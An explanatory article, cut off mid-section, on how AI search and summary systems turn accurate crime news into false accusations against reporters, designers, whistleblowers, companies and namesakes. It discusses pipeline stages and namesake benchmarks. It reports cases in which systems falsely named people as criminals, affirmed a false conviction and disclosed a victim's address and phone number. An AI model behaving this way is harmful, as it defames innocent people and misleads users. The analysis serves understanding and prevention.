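# How AI systems that summarize crime news attribute crimes to the wrong people

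## How a retrieval system answers a question from crime news

AI search tools such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews answer questions about the news by finding web articles and writing a short summary with links. A question about a crime usually calls for names, and some summaries give the wrong one. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, falsely presented the German court reporter Martin Bernklau as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Such errors can occur even when the newspaper's article is correct, because a system can lose or confuse information about people at several stages between the published page and the finished answer.

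A retrieval-augmented system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, which writes the answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term and the basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words. A retriever scored how relevant each piece was to the question, and a language model called BART generated an answer from the question and the best-scoring pieces.

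Commercial AI search keeps this outline but changes most of the parts. It searches the web instead of a frozen copy of Wikipedia, and the language model now writes the search queries itself and can search again if it needs more. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, can run a search, open a page and find text within a page. OpenAI's "deep research" mode often draws on hundreds of sources. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, according to the documentation of Anthropic's *Web search tool*.

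### What a crime report contains

A news article about a crime holds more than an account of events. Around the text stands the article metadata, which is information about the article itself: headline, date, topic tags, the byline that names the writer, and credits for the photographer or illustrator. Inside the text are people in different roles, a role being what a person is in relation to the story, such as accused, victim, witness, lawyer or judge. Many of the sentences are statements that the reporter credits to someone else. An invented article has most of this in 34 words:

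> By Rita. Illustration by Ivan. Adam, 41, was charged on Monday with defrauding a widow. "He emptied her account," prosecutor Paula told the court. Adam denies it. Wendy, a bank clerk, reported the transfers.

Who wrote the article, who made a claim in it and who committed the crime are separate questions. Rita wrote the article, and Ivan drew the picture. Paula said that Adam emptied the account, which Adam denied. Prosecutors have accused Adam, but no court has decided whether he did it. Newspaper readers keep these questions apart almost without noticing, helped by page layout and habit. A language model receives a string of text in which five names appear near the words "defrauding a widow", and only one of them belongs to the accused.

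Legal status adds a complication because it changes. Police suspect someone, prosecutors bring a charge, a court convicts or acquits, and a higher court may reverse the verdict. An article records the status on the day of publication. If a jury acquits Adam next spring, Monday's article will probably stay online. Although it was accurate when published, a summary that draws on it alone will wrongly present Adam as a defendant awaiting trial. The system also needs the article's date from the metadata to identify which Monday it was.

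### From web page to passage

A web page arrives as HTML, code in which the article sits among menus, advertisements, picture captions and links to other stories. A program called an extractor has to keep the article and discard the rest. *Fundus* (Dallabetta, Dobberstein et al., 2024) tested six general-purpose extractors on 80 articles from 16 English-language news sites and compared their output with hand-copied text. It gave each extractor an F1 score, which combines how much of the article the extractor kept with how much of its output belonged to the article. The best, Trafilatura, averaged about 90 out of 100 but scored only 42 on Fox News, and every extractor scored below 60 on at least one site. Another, BTE, kept 98% of the article text, but about a fifth of its output was not article text.

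The same team's tool scored almost 98 with rules written by hand for each newspaper. It also stores title, authors, date, topics and body in separate fields, so the reporter's name stays labeled as the author's. Because someone has to write the rules for every site, this approach suits a few dozen newspapers better than the whole web. According to *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark for extractors, general rule-based tools still dominate in production because they are fast and reliable; extractors built on language models take 36 to 237 times as long per page. *PACE* (2026) notes that the general tools may have trouble with captions and structured metadata, where the names of uninvolved people appear in a crime story.

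If an extractor drops the byline, the model can't identify the writer from the article. If it keeps the credits but loses the punctuation and line breaks, it could turn the invented article into "Illustration by Ivan Adam, 41, was charged on Monday", creating a defendant, Ivan Adam, who does not exist. The published tests measure text overlap rather than mistakes about people, and commercial engines may use other extractors, so the tests don't show how often such errors happen.

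Next the system splits the text into passages, often a few hundred words long, and stores, retrieves and shows each one to the model as a unit. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of characters or tokens (words or parts of words). A recursive splitter first looks for a natural break, such as the end of a section, paragraph or sentence, and cuts again only where a piece is still too long. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) warns that both methods can separate related sentences, or a pronoun from the name it stands for. The invented article would fit into a single 100-word passage of the 2020 kind, but a 600-word court report would fill six. "He emptied her account" could then land in a passage that never mentions Adam but has another man's name close by.

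One remedy is to replace pronouns with names before indexing, which *From Ambiguity to Accuracy* (2025) found was associated with better retrieval. Another is to put a note of 50 to 100 tokens before each passage to explain its place in the document. Anthropic proposed this in 2024, and *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it. For the stray quotation, the note might be "from a report on the fraud charge against Adam". Website owners have little role in either remedy. Google tells them they don't need to break their pages into small pieces, since its systems can pick out the relevant part of a page on several topics.

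### Indexing, search and ranking

An index makes the passages searchable. A keyword index records which words occur where. An embedding index stores a vector for each passage, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Lewis and colleagues used embeddings, and their formula for the probability of retrieving passage z for question x was

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) ),

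where d(z) and q(x) are the vectors of the passage and the question, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A larger sum makes the passage a likelier choice. The score rates the passage as a whole, and nothing in it marks who did what. A question about the defrauded widow brings up the invented article with all five names in it.

Many systems rank passages in two steps. The replica of an AI search engine in *SAGEO Arena* (2026) first collects candidates with BM25, a standard formula for keyword matching. A slower model, called a reranker, then scores each query-passage pair. The replica also attaches structural information about the document to every passage, so the passage keeps some of its context.

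Commercial engines are harder to study from outside. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, repeatedly sent 651 questions about US home internet to the small models that OpenAI and Google offer to developers, and logged the searches. ChatGPT turned each question into about four queries, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. It worded the queries differently each time. Two runs on the same day shared 2.7% of their queries and 15% of their cited pages. If the same is true of crime questions, two people who ask about the same case on the same afternoon may get answers based on different articles, and someone who reports a false accusation may be unable to reproduce it.

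In 28% of its search queries, ChatGPT also included a brand that the user had not mentioned. It did this far more often when the model already linked that brand to the question. A model that links a person's name to a type of crime could plausibly add the name to its searches in the same way, although Chen and Koudas tested only brands.

Google calls its version of this step "query fan-out" and says that the pages come from its ordinary index and core ranking systems. However, in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries and found that nearly 30% of the websites cited in the Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query.

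### Prompt, answer and citations

The system now assembles the prompt, the text that the language model receives: the question, some instructions and the search results. In the 2020 design the model processed each passage separately, and the program combined the outcomes in a weighted sum,

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where y is the answer and the sum runs over the retrieved passages. Current systems commonly put many results into one prompt. Articles about two different men called Adam can then stand one after the other, with only the model's handling of the text to keep them apart.

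The format of a search result determines which metadata the model receives. Developers who supply their own documents to Claude, Anthropic's model, provide a source, a title and the text, according to Anthropic's *Search results*. There is no author field, so Claude receives a byline only if the developer includes it in the text or title. Results from Claude's own web search contain an address, a title, the content and a "page age", which Anthropic defines as when the site was last updated. That date can be later than the publication date, which matters in a criminal case. In newer versions of web search, Claude also writes code that filters the results before they enter the prompt. This saves space but can also remove a credit line or a denial.

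The order of the sources also affects which ones some models cite. Chen and Koudas gave models eight sources for each of 100 questions and rotated their order. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last, while position did not affect Gemini's citations.

The model then generates the answer token by token, using the prompt and what it retains from training. Its training can help when retrieval fails. On one set of questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. But training can also supply a name that no article connects to the crime. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT named a brand unprompted, in 46% of cases none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand. An equivalent figure for people in crime stories would be useful.

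Finally, citations link sentences in the answer to the documents said to support them. In Google's developer interface, each citation consists of a web address and two numbers marking where the cited part of the answer begins and ends. OpenAI uses the same scheme. Anthropic's citations also quote up to 150 characters of the source; the first 150 characters of the invented article would end just before Adam's denial. Some sentences get no citation, which *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) explicitly allows for in its description of these engines.

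The links tend to be genuine. In Chen and Koudas's study, all 22,315 addresses that ChatGPT cited were pages that its search had returned. Whether a cited page supports the sentence it is attached to has to be tested separately. A page supports a sentence if a reader of the page would agree that it says what the sentence claims. A false accusation can therefore carry a working link to a real and careful article.

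### How accurate articles become a false answer

Suppose a user asks who defrauded the widow. In a role error, the answer gives someone named in the article or its byline another person's role, for instance by falsely saying that Rita, the reporter, defrauded the widow. An identity error merges facts about two people or companies with the same or similar names. The answer might attach the fraud charge to a different Adam, a dentist who faces no charges. Lost attribution means stating as fact what the source credits to someone. For example, the answer might say that Adam emptied a widow's account, which Paula alleges and Adam denies.

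Role errors probably come from missing labels and badly placed cuts, and identity errors from prompts that mix articles about namesakes. Any summary can easily lose the attribution of a claim, because a phrase like "prosecutor Paula told the court" seems unnecessary. Errors can also combine, as in the false sentence "Rita emptied a widow's account", which presents the reporter as the accused and an allegation as fact. Someone who sees only the finished answer usually cannot tell which stage failed.

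In all these examples the article about the fraud charge is accurate. Google warns in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that both features may "misinterpret web content or miss context". Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found no support in the cited pages for 11.0% of them. Some of those claims may still be true, and the figure is not specific to crime news. The researchers also found that the credibility of the sources was largely independent of how faithfully the claims reflected the cited pages, which matters more for crime news. Restricting a system to reputable newspapers would remove some bad sources, but the system could still turn an accurate court report into an accusation against the reporter who wrote it.

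## When the reporter or illustrator is named as the criminal

Martin Bernklau spent decades reporting on trials at the district court in Tübingen, in southwest Germany. In 2024 he entered his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to check how his articles were doing online. Copilot answered with a false criminal record, he told the broadcaster SWR, in a report that the video translation company alugha has put online in English. The cases were real, but the defendants were other people whose trials Bernklau had covered.

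Copilot's false answers were detailed. Heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* quotes one that began "A 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau from Tübingen/Calw district" and falsely said he had confessed to child abuse and shown remorse. Another falsely described him as a 37-year-old drug addict from Rastatt who had escaped and taken a hostage. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports a third false story, in which he was a mortician who exploited grieving women. When Bernklau asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot falsely said yes and called it unfortunate that someone with such a past had a family. It also gave his address, phone number and directions to his home.

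Copilot gave Bernklau's age as both 54 and 37, so it seems to have copied descriptions of separate defendants almost whole and put his name on each. German newspapers usually withhold a defendant's name and write something like "a 54-year-old man from the Calw district" instead, so the only full names in a report may be those of the reporter, the judge and the lawyers. The false sentence about Bernklau reads like one of these descriptions with his name inserted. This is an inference, because Microsoft has not said which articles Copilot drew on.

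In The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024), Bernklau described testing Copilot by entering the name and town of a criminal judge he knew. Copilot falsely named the judge as the offender in a sexual abuse case that the judge had decided against a psychotherapist a few weeks earlier. The error can therefore affect people who appear in a story as well as its author. Copilot also made a false attribution that didn't involve a crime, crediting Bernklau with writing a play about the serial killer Fritz Haarmann that was on his culture blog.

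### Bernklau's attempts to get the answers removed

Bernklau first went to the authorities. Prosecutors in Tübingen declined his criminal complaint, saying that no real person had authored the accusations. Bavaria's data protection authority contacted Microsoft, and the false answers disappeared but returned three days later. His lawyer then sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist demand. When SWR asked for comment, the company pointed to its terms of use. According to Jessica Heesen, an AI expert whom SWR interviewed, those terms excluded liability for Copilot's answers and described the product as meant for entertainment.

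Bernklau hesitated for a long time before going public, because publicity would spread the false claims further. Going public may have helped more than his complaints did. After SWR's report, The Decoder asked Copilot who Bernklau was, and Copilot answered that an AI system had falsely labeled him a criminal. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, describes this correction as an automatic response that Microsoft built for questions about the case. That may be right, but Perplexity, which Microsoft doesn't run, gave The Decoder a similar answer based on SWR's article. A news report about the error can apparently be enough to change what a search-based system answers.

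The corrected answer was still flawed, because Copilot listed among its sources videos of the Nuremberg trials and of a German footballer singing the national anthem. By then, Bernklau had the impression that Copilot was blocking his name altogether, and he told The Register that its behavior had been changing daily, even hourly, for three months. These accounts may all be accurate for the time when each person looked. Blocking a name also stops true answers about that person along with the false ones.

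In *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, a May report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Ibrahim (2026) described Bernklau as retired and wrote that his attempt at legal action had initially failed. No court ruling on his claims against Microsoft appears to be public.

### The Herald's designer

In October 2025, a similar error affected a graphic designer at the *Sydney Morning Herald*. The designer had illustrated, but not written, an article about Cheryl Grimmer, a three-year-old who went missing in Australia in 1970. The paper credited the designer by name, which the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) calls usual newspaper practice. A politician had named the suspect in parliament, where legal privilege protects speakers, but the press could not legally print the name.

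Someone then asked Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, for the name, and it falsely gave the designer's name. Jordan Baker reported in the *Herald* that the answer cited eight websites, none of which named the designer. Google quickly corrected the answer.

The designer's name most likely came from the *Herald*'s own page, which AI Mode could have retrieved without including it among its eight citations. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited only a few of the pages it consulted. The name could also have come from a search snippet or a copy of the article on another site. Training is a much less likely source, because a model would have had little chance to learn a link between this designer and a 1970 crime before the illustration existed.

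In both the *Herald*'s case and Bernklau's, the press did not name the person the user might have expected to read about, a similarity the usual retellings leave out. The defendants Bernklau covered were probably anonymous, and the Australian suspect had to be. The sources described a crime without naming the offender, and nearby they named someone with no obvious part in the events.

AI answers wrongly said that two other reporters had bought houses they had written about. The mechanism could be the same as in the crime stories. Property stories often leave the buyer anonymous too, and the byline may then be one of the few full names on the page.

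### A company that was only mentioned, and a whistleblower

The error also occurs when the real defendants are named, so an unnamed offender can't be the whole explanation. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, alleges in a lawsuit that a Google AI Overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* summarizes the complaint, which alleges that Google cited four sources that didn't support the accusation, including a *Star Tribune* article that mentioned Wolf River but didn't call it a defendant.

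This is a clear role error. The article mentioned both Wolf River and the lawsuit, and the Overview identified the right company but misstated its connection to the suit. An identity error instead confuses one person with another. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges an error of this kind, accusing Google of falsely giving him the criminal record of another man with the same surname.

The company says the false answer drove away customers, including one who canceled a $150,000 project. It is seeking between $110 million and $210 million. Google moved the suit to federal court, but on January 9, 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had asked too late and sent the case back to the state court in Ramsey County. yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese overview of such disputes, found no report of a ruling on the merits by November 15, 2026, so the account of the four sources still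 rests on Wolf River's own complaint.

Brian Hood's case shows that a chatbot can name the person who exposed a crime as a criminal even without running a search. Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had years earlier exposed bribery at Securency, a maker of banknote material. The Supreme Court of Victoria had commended his courage, according to UTS's *Test case tanks*. ChatGPT falsely said he had taken part in the bribery and, by his account, that he had been convicted and given a prison term. *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (Prakash, 2023) reported that Hood was considering what could have been the first defamation suit against a chatbot.

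In early 2023, the version of ChatGPT that most people used had no web search and answered from what it retained from training. The error therefore could not have come from an extractor misreading a byline or a search ranking bringing up the wrong page, yet ChatGPT still described Hood, the whistleblower, as an offender. Many articles about the scandal presumably mentioned Hood, the bribes and the prosecutions that followed, but the model failed to reproduce how they were related.

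Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the answer. O'Brien Solicitors, an Australian law firm, writes that the correction came before Hood filed a case. He had dropped the matter by February 2024, mainly because of the cost. By then a newer version of ChatGPT described him differently, and an older one produced an error message when users asked about him.

### Where a role can get lost

None of the three companies appears to have publicly explained what caused the false answers. Microsoft told The Register that it had investigated Bernklau's case and taken "appropriate and immediate action", and it advised users to check the links. Outsiders have to infer the cause from the false answers and from what they know about how such systems process a page.

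On a news site, readers can recognize a byline by its layout: it has its own line, often in smaller type, and may link to a profile of the writer. Extracting the page as plain text removes the layout, so in English only the word "by" is left to mark the author. But "by" can also introduce the person who did something. If the headline "Widow defrauded" is followed by the byline "By Rita", losing the line break produces "Widow defrauded By Rita", which falsely accuses the reporter. The German word "von" is ambiguous in the same way.

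Picture credits can also mislead an AI system if the text extractor drops part of them. A name under a picture usually belongs to the person shown, so if the extractor reduces "Illustration: Ivan" to "Ivan", Ivan looks like the subject of the drawing. If the drawing illustrates a murder case, that could be enough to suggest he is a suspect. This fits the error about the *Herald*'s designer, although nobody outside Google can check what text AI Mode received.

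The usual tests of extractors would hardly notice. Take a 600-word article from which an extractor loses only the word "Illustration". Everything it keeps belongs to the article, so its precision is 1, and its recall is 599/600. The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.999,

or 99.9 out of 100. By that measure the extraction is nearly perfect, and the one missing word is the designer's role.

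**Splitting.** If a system cuts the 600-word article into six passages, only one contains the byline. That alone would not accuse anyone. But some systems, like the replica in *SAGEO Arena*, attach information about the whole document to every passage. If that information includes "Rita" but not "author", each passage about the fraud begins with her name, and she may be mistaken for the criminal.

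The user's question can also reintroduce the reporter's name. Suppose someone asks about a reporter, and the search finds an article he wrote and gives the model a passage from the middle, in which "a 54-year-old man" stands trial. Because the search presented this passage as relevant to the question, the model can easily treat the unnamed man as the reporter. The false answer about Bernklau seems to have arisen this way. A reporter's profile page could have a similar effect, since it lists one crime after another under the reporter's name.

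Splitting an article can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. It could plausibly cause errors with bylines too, but that is only an argument by analogy. In Wolf River's case, splitting could have separated the company's name from the sentence explaining why the article mentioned it, but TechHelp's summary of the complaint doesn't show whether that happened.

**Ranking.** Keyword formulas such as BM25 give rare words more weight. The weight of a word is roughly

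ln(N / n),

where N is the number of documents in the index and n the number that contain the word. Imagine an index of one million pages, of which 100 contain a reporter's surname and 20,000 the name of the town. The surname gets a weight of ln(10,000), about 9.2, and the town ln(50), about 3.9. A search for both will favor pages with the surname, and for a court reporter most of these are court reports. The formula gives the same credit for a surname in the byline as for one in the dock.

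This would explain why Copilot produced several false records for Bernklau instead of one. A court reporter's name appears on the coverage of hundreds of trials, so a search for it can put a child abuse case, a hostage-taking and a fraud into the same prompt. The same goes for judges. In these cases, ranking selects the texts in which the role error can do the most damage, although it doesn't cause the error.

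The question "What is the suspect's name?" implies that there is a name to find. In the *Herald*'s case there was a suspect, but the press could not publish the name. The right response was abstention, or declining to answer when the sources do not contain the answer. But a language model writes one token at a time. Once an answer begins with "The suspect's name is", almost any grammatical continuation is a name, so the model has to supply one even when the sources do not name the suspect.

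Most people in a crime story have labels, such as the victim, her brother, the detective or the member of parliament. A model that handles those labels correctly will rule these people out as the criminal, leaving the person whose label the extractor lost. If this happened in Sydney, the model wrongly chose the designer's name because it was the only one without a known role in the story, and a model that was better at reading the rest of the article might have been more likely to make the same mistake.

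Users can also ask questions that presuppose guilt. Bernklau's follow-up asked whether he was really a convicted father, and Copilot repeated the false claim that he had been convicted. In the case that led a Munich court to hold Google responsible for false AI Overviews in 2026, the searches combined a publisher's name with a German term for "fraud scheme", according to TechHelp. A leading question can make a role error more likely but isn't necessary for one, since Bernklau's first query was only a name and a town.

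### What word association explains

The most common explanation, which Thorne argues for in his Nieman Lab article, is that a language model learns which words tend to appear together. Bernklau's name appeared near words for abuse, violence and fraud for years, so those words are the most likely to follow when someone asks about him. Thorne did not test this explanation.

This explanation correctly predicts that court reporters, judges and whistleblowers will attract false accusations. It also explains why reporters may be more exposed than the people they write about. Suppose Rita has written 50 articles about fraud, while five articles covered Adam's fraud trial. Rita's name then appears with the word "fraud" in ten times as many articles as Adam's. The explanation also applies to Hood, whom a system without search falsely described as convicted.

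But the distance between words doesn't show who did what to whom. "Adam defrauded Rita" and "Rita defrauded Adam" contain the same three words at the same distances, but the culprit is different. A system that only counted which names occur near which crimes could learn that Rita has something to do with fraud, but not whether she committed it, prosecuted it or wrote about it. Language models also take word order into account, which is why they usually get such sentences right. Word association alone can't explain role errors, because it doesn't account for the step from "connected with" a crime to "guilty of" it.

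The Register's reporter also asked Copilot about himself. It returned a passable summary with links. When he clicked on a suggested question about his articles, it listed invented headlines on subjects he had covered. It still treated him as a journalist and didn't mistake him for an executive, though his name must have appeared near many companies and products over the years. One reporter's test proves little about crime reporters, but it suggests that a writer's name appearing near a subject isn't enough to make Copilot confuse the writer with the people in the story.

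Thorne also attributes the problem to the training data, but the judge's case doesn't fit this explanation well. Bernklau says the judgment was only a few weeks old when he ran his test. Companies train models on text collected well before release, so Copilot most likely found the case through a web search and misread it then. The case of the *Herald*'s designer also suggests a web search error. The evidence is mixed for the false record Copilot gave Bernklau himself, because his articles were old enough to be in the training data and were also available online. The Register's reporter repeated his question about his articles and got real ones with links the second time, so Copilot apparently didn't always search the web to answer the same question.

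The possible remedies depend on this difference. Thorne writes that a permanent fix would require removing Bernklau's name as the author of his articles, so that the model no longer connects the two. If the fault lies in how the system processes a page after the search, it might work better to keep the name and make sure the word "author" stays attached to it. Neither change would have helped Wolf River, whose name was not missing a byline label.

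To separate these explanations, researchers could take a set of court reports and vary whether the byline is clearly labeled, runs into the text or is missing, and whether the article names the defendant. They would then ask the same model the same questions about each version. If association is the main cause, labels should make little difference, because the reporter's name is equally close to the crime with or without them. If lost labels are the cause, errors should cluster in the versions where the byline runs into the text. If models fill in a name when the press withholds the defendant's, they should accuse reporters least often when the article names the defendant. Microsoft and Google could also learn something from their own records, if they kept the text their models received before wrongly naming Bernklau and the designer as criminals.

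## When two people with one name are merged

In an identity error, the system attributes a real offender's record to someone else with the same or a similar name, unlike a role error, where it has the right person but gives them the wrong role.

Suppose the town in the invented article has a second Adam, a cellist. A concert listing reads:

> Adam, 38, plays Bach at the town hall on Friday. The cellist released his third album in March.

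A user who is thinking of going asks who Adam is. The search finds the listing and Rita's article about the fraud charge. The system answers that Adam is a cellist with three albums and that prosecutors charged him on Monday with defrauding a widow. The cellist faces no charges. Both pages are accurate, and each half of the answer is true of one of the two men, but "him" wrongly refers to the cellist. A clearer byline would not have prevented this mistake. The model could have told the men apart by comparing the ages in the two texts, 41 and 38.

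Copilot seems to have merged Martin Bernklau with the defendants in his own reports, but they did not share his name. His byline connected him to them, so "role error" describes his case better. Systems can also merge companies, which was an issue in the Munich case against Google.

### The false record of Ashley MacIsaac

In December 2025 Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton in Canada, was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. Its leaders canceled the concert after reading a Google AI Overview about him. Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him* reports that the Overview falsely stated he had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring and other offenses and was on the national sex offender registry.

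The convictions belonged to another man. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reported that Google's AI Overview had blended MacIsaac's biography with that of a man with the same surname, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador. The First Nation apologized publicly and called it "a case of mistaken identity", as Godin reported in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*. Google's spokesperson said that Overviews change often and that the company uses mistakes to improve them, but did not explain this one.

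English-language newspapers usually print a person's full name once and only the surname after that, which can make it hard for a system to distinguish two men who share only a surname. If the system splits a trial report into passages, most of them will contain "MacIsaac" with no first name. A search for "Ashley MacIsaac" can match those passages on the surname alone, and the model may then receive a sentence about a conviction with nothing to show which MacIsaac it concerns. This explanation is a guess, because Google has not published what text its model received.

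A later search fits the guess. By the time The Globe and Mail reported on the case, searching for MacIsaac's name alone no longer produced an AI biography. But searching for his name and a town connected to the other man still returned a summary that falsely described the fiddler as "convicted of sexual assault". The town probably brought up articles about the other man, and the system again attached them to the name in the query. That summary later disappeared too. Google seems to have corrected the results for particular searches before the system could reliably tell the two men apart.

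MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, seeking 1.5 million Canadian dollars. He argued that the AI Overview was defectively designed and that Google knew, or ought to have known, that it could return false information. According to rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026), he also complained that Google had neither apologized nor admitted the statements were untrue.

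The suit ended within six months. Ridder (2026), writing for the news agency The Canadian Press in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reported that a notice of discontinuance was filed on July 29. The notice doesn't include a reason, and neither MacIsaac nor Google answered the agency's questions. MacIsaac had told reporters in December that he couldn't afford a case that might take years, but nobody has confirmed that money was the reason. No court tested his claims, so the public account of the merger comes from MacIsaac, the First Nation and the press.

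### *Battle v. Microsoft*

In 2023, Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran who teaches and writes about aerospace, found that an AI summary in Microsoft's search engine Bing had merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name is spelled differently. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* explains that Jeffrey Leon Battle belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

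According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the summary began with "Jeffrey Battle, also known as The Aerospace Professor" and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". Jeffrey Leon Battle received that prison sentence, not the professor. If the quotation is exact, the summary also misspelled the professor's first name as "Jeffrey", the convicted man's spelling.

The word "however" could not have come from any source. It makes the prison sentence look like a surprising turn in the professor's life, and using only the surname after it hides the switch to a different person. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows such cases, points out in the Technology Policy Institute's *Large Libel Models* that someone who saw ordinary search results might have noticed two people whose names were spelled differently. The AI summary removed that chance, though it did link to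 the Wikipedia page of Jeffrey Leon Battle, according to the complaint as quoted by the law firm BCLP. An attentive user could still have found the middle name there, but a hurried one would have seen a real page that confirmed the conviction.

Battle sued in July 2023 without a lawyer, asking for money and the permanent removal of the false information. On October 23, 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ordered arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold without deciding whether the summary was defamatory (*Battle v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2024). The court found that Battle had agreed to Microsoft's terms of service when he opened an account in December 2003 and again when the company updated them. The updated terms require disputes over Bing and Copilot to go to a private arbitrator. BCLP comments that the outcome of the arbitration may never become public.

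Lawyers treat this kind of error as a separate category. Browning (2026), in the *Elon Law Review*, calls it "libel by juxtaposition", which presents accurate information about two people together so that it seems to be about one. He classifies the false claims about Brian Hood and Wolf River as "libel by hallucination" because they were not true of anyone with a similar name. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) likewise distinguishes Battle's complaint from suits over summaries that overstate what a document alleges.

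Newspapers made the same mistake before chatbots existed. Browning recalls that in the 1990s the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* reported the indictment of the Arkansas lawyer Eugene Fitzhugh but mistakenly printed a photograph of J. Michael Fitzhugh, another lawyer in the state. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a verdict for J. Michael Fitzhugh. The two men shared a surname, a profession and a state, which is more than the two MacIsaacs are known to have shared.

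### Experiments with namesakes

Court cases provide examples of merged biographies but don't show how readily language models produce them. In 2024 three research teams tested this by giving models documents about different people or things with the same name.

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, built 36,098 questions from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. One question asks in which state Judge Day was born. Wikipedia has three judges of that name, born in Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. The model receives a 100-word passage about each judge and has to answer from those passages alone. A complete answer gives each birthplace with the full name of the judge it belongs to. The researchers sorted all other answers into four incomplete types. GPT-4, which they tested on 500 questions, gave these shares:

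| Type of answer | For the question about Judge Day | GPT-4 | GPT-4 after two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | All three judges, each with his birthplace | 39% | 59% |
| Partial | Two of the three judges, each with his birthplace | 25% | 24% |
| No answer | The passages don't contain the information | 3% | 1% |
| Ambiguous | "Judge Day was born in Ohio." | 12% | 3% |
| Merged | "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio." | 21% | 13% |

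Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the most problematic. They think an ambiguous answer can be acceptable if one of the namesakes is much better known than the others. But when the answer reports a criminal charge, an ambiguous one is about as dangerous as a merged one. "Adam was charged with fraud" doesn't mention the cello, but a reader who asked about the cellist will think it refers to him. Merged and ambiguous answers together made up a third of GPT-4's answers without examples, and either type could put a charge on the wrong person.

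A larger model wasn't necessarily better. The version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) gave a complete answer to 27% of the questions, while the version with 13 billion did so for 13%. Each version merged the namesakes in more than a fifth of its answers.

The automatic sorting checks whether an answer contains each birthplace and each full name, but not whether they are paired correctly. It could therefore count an answer as complete even if the answer swapped the two Adams, giving the cellist the fraud charge and the accused man the album. Lee and colleagues were aware of this and found no such swap in the 600 answers they read.

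Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Who*, used simpler questions in their test set, WhoQA. Its 5,152 questions ask for basic facts, such as George Washington's occupation when the documents describe three men of that name: a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. Each question has between two and eight different answers. When the researchers showed the models one document at a time, all 11 found the answer more than 91% of the time. With all the documents shown together, accuracy fell to 84% for the best model, Llama 3 70B, 36% for GPT-3.5 and 10% for the worst model.

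Part of this drop comes from a stricter rule, because an answer to the combined documents had to include every person's fact. But the rule can't explain most of it. GPT-3.5 found single answers 97.9% of the time. If it had missed each one independently at that rate, it would still have got all eight answers right in

0.979⁸ ≈ 0.84,

or 84% of the hardest questions. Its actual score was less than half of that. Warning GPT-3.5 that the documents conflicted, with a few examples, raised its score to 59%.

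WhoQA's accuracy figure is an imperfect measure of false accusations. An answer counts as correct if it contains all the expected facts, so "George Washington was a president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist" would pass, although it merges three men. The test also counts some safe answers as wrong. Pham and colleagues reviewed questions on which GPT-3.5 gave none of the expected answers, and found that it had declined to answer 99% of them, often saying that several people shared the name and asking which one the user meant. The researchers call this safe but of no direct benefit to the user. Asking which person the user means is a good answer, though, when the question is whether someone has a conviction. Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B declined to answer only 8% of the questions it failed, and often chose one person without mentioning the others.

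### How a factuality score can approve a merged biography

Developers often measure a model's accuracy by splitting its answer into small statements and checking each one. FActScore, a widely used measure from 2023, works this way. For an answer containing a list A of facts,

FActScore = (1 / |A|) · Σ 1[C supports a],

where |A| is the number of facts, the sum runs over every fact a in the list, and C is the whole reference source, such as Wikipedia. The bracket counts as 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't.

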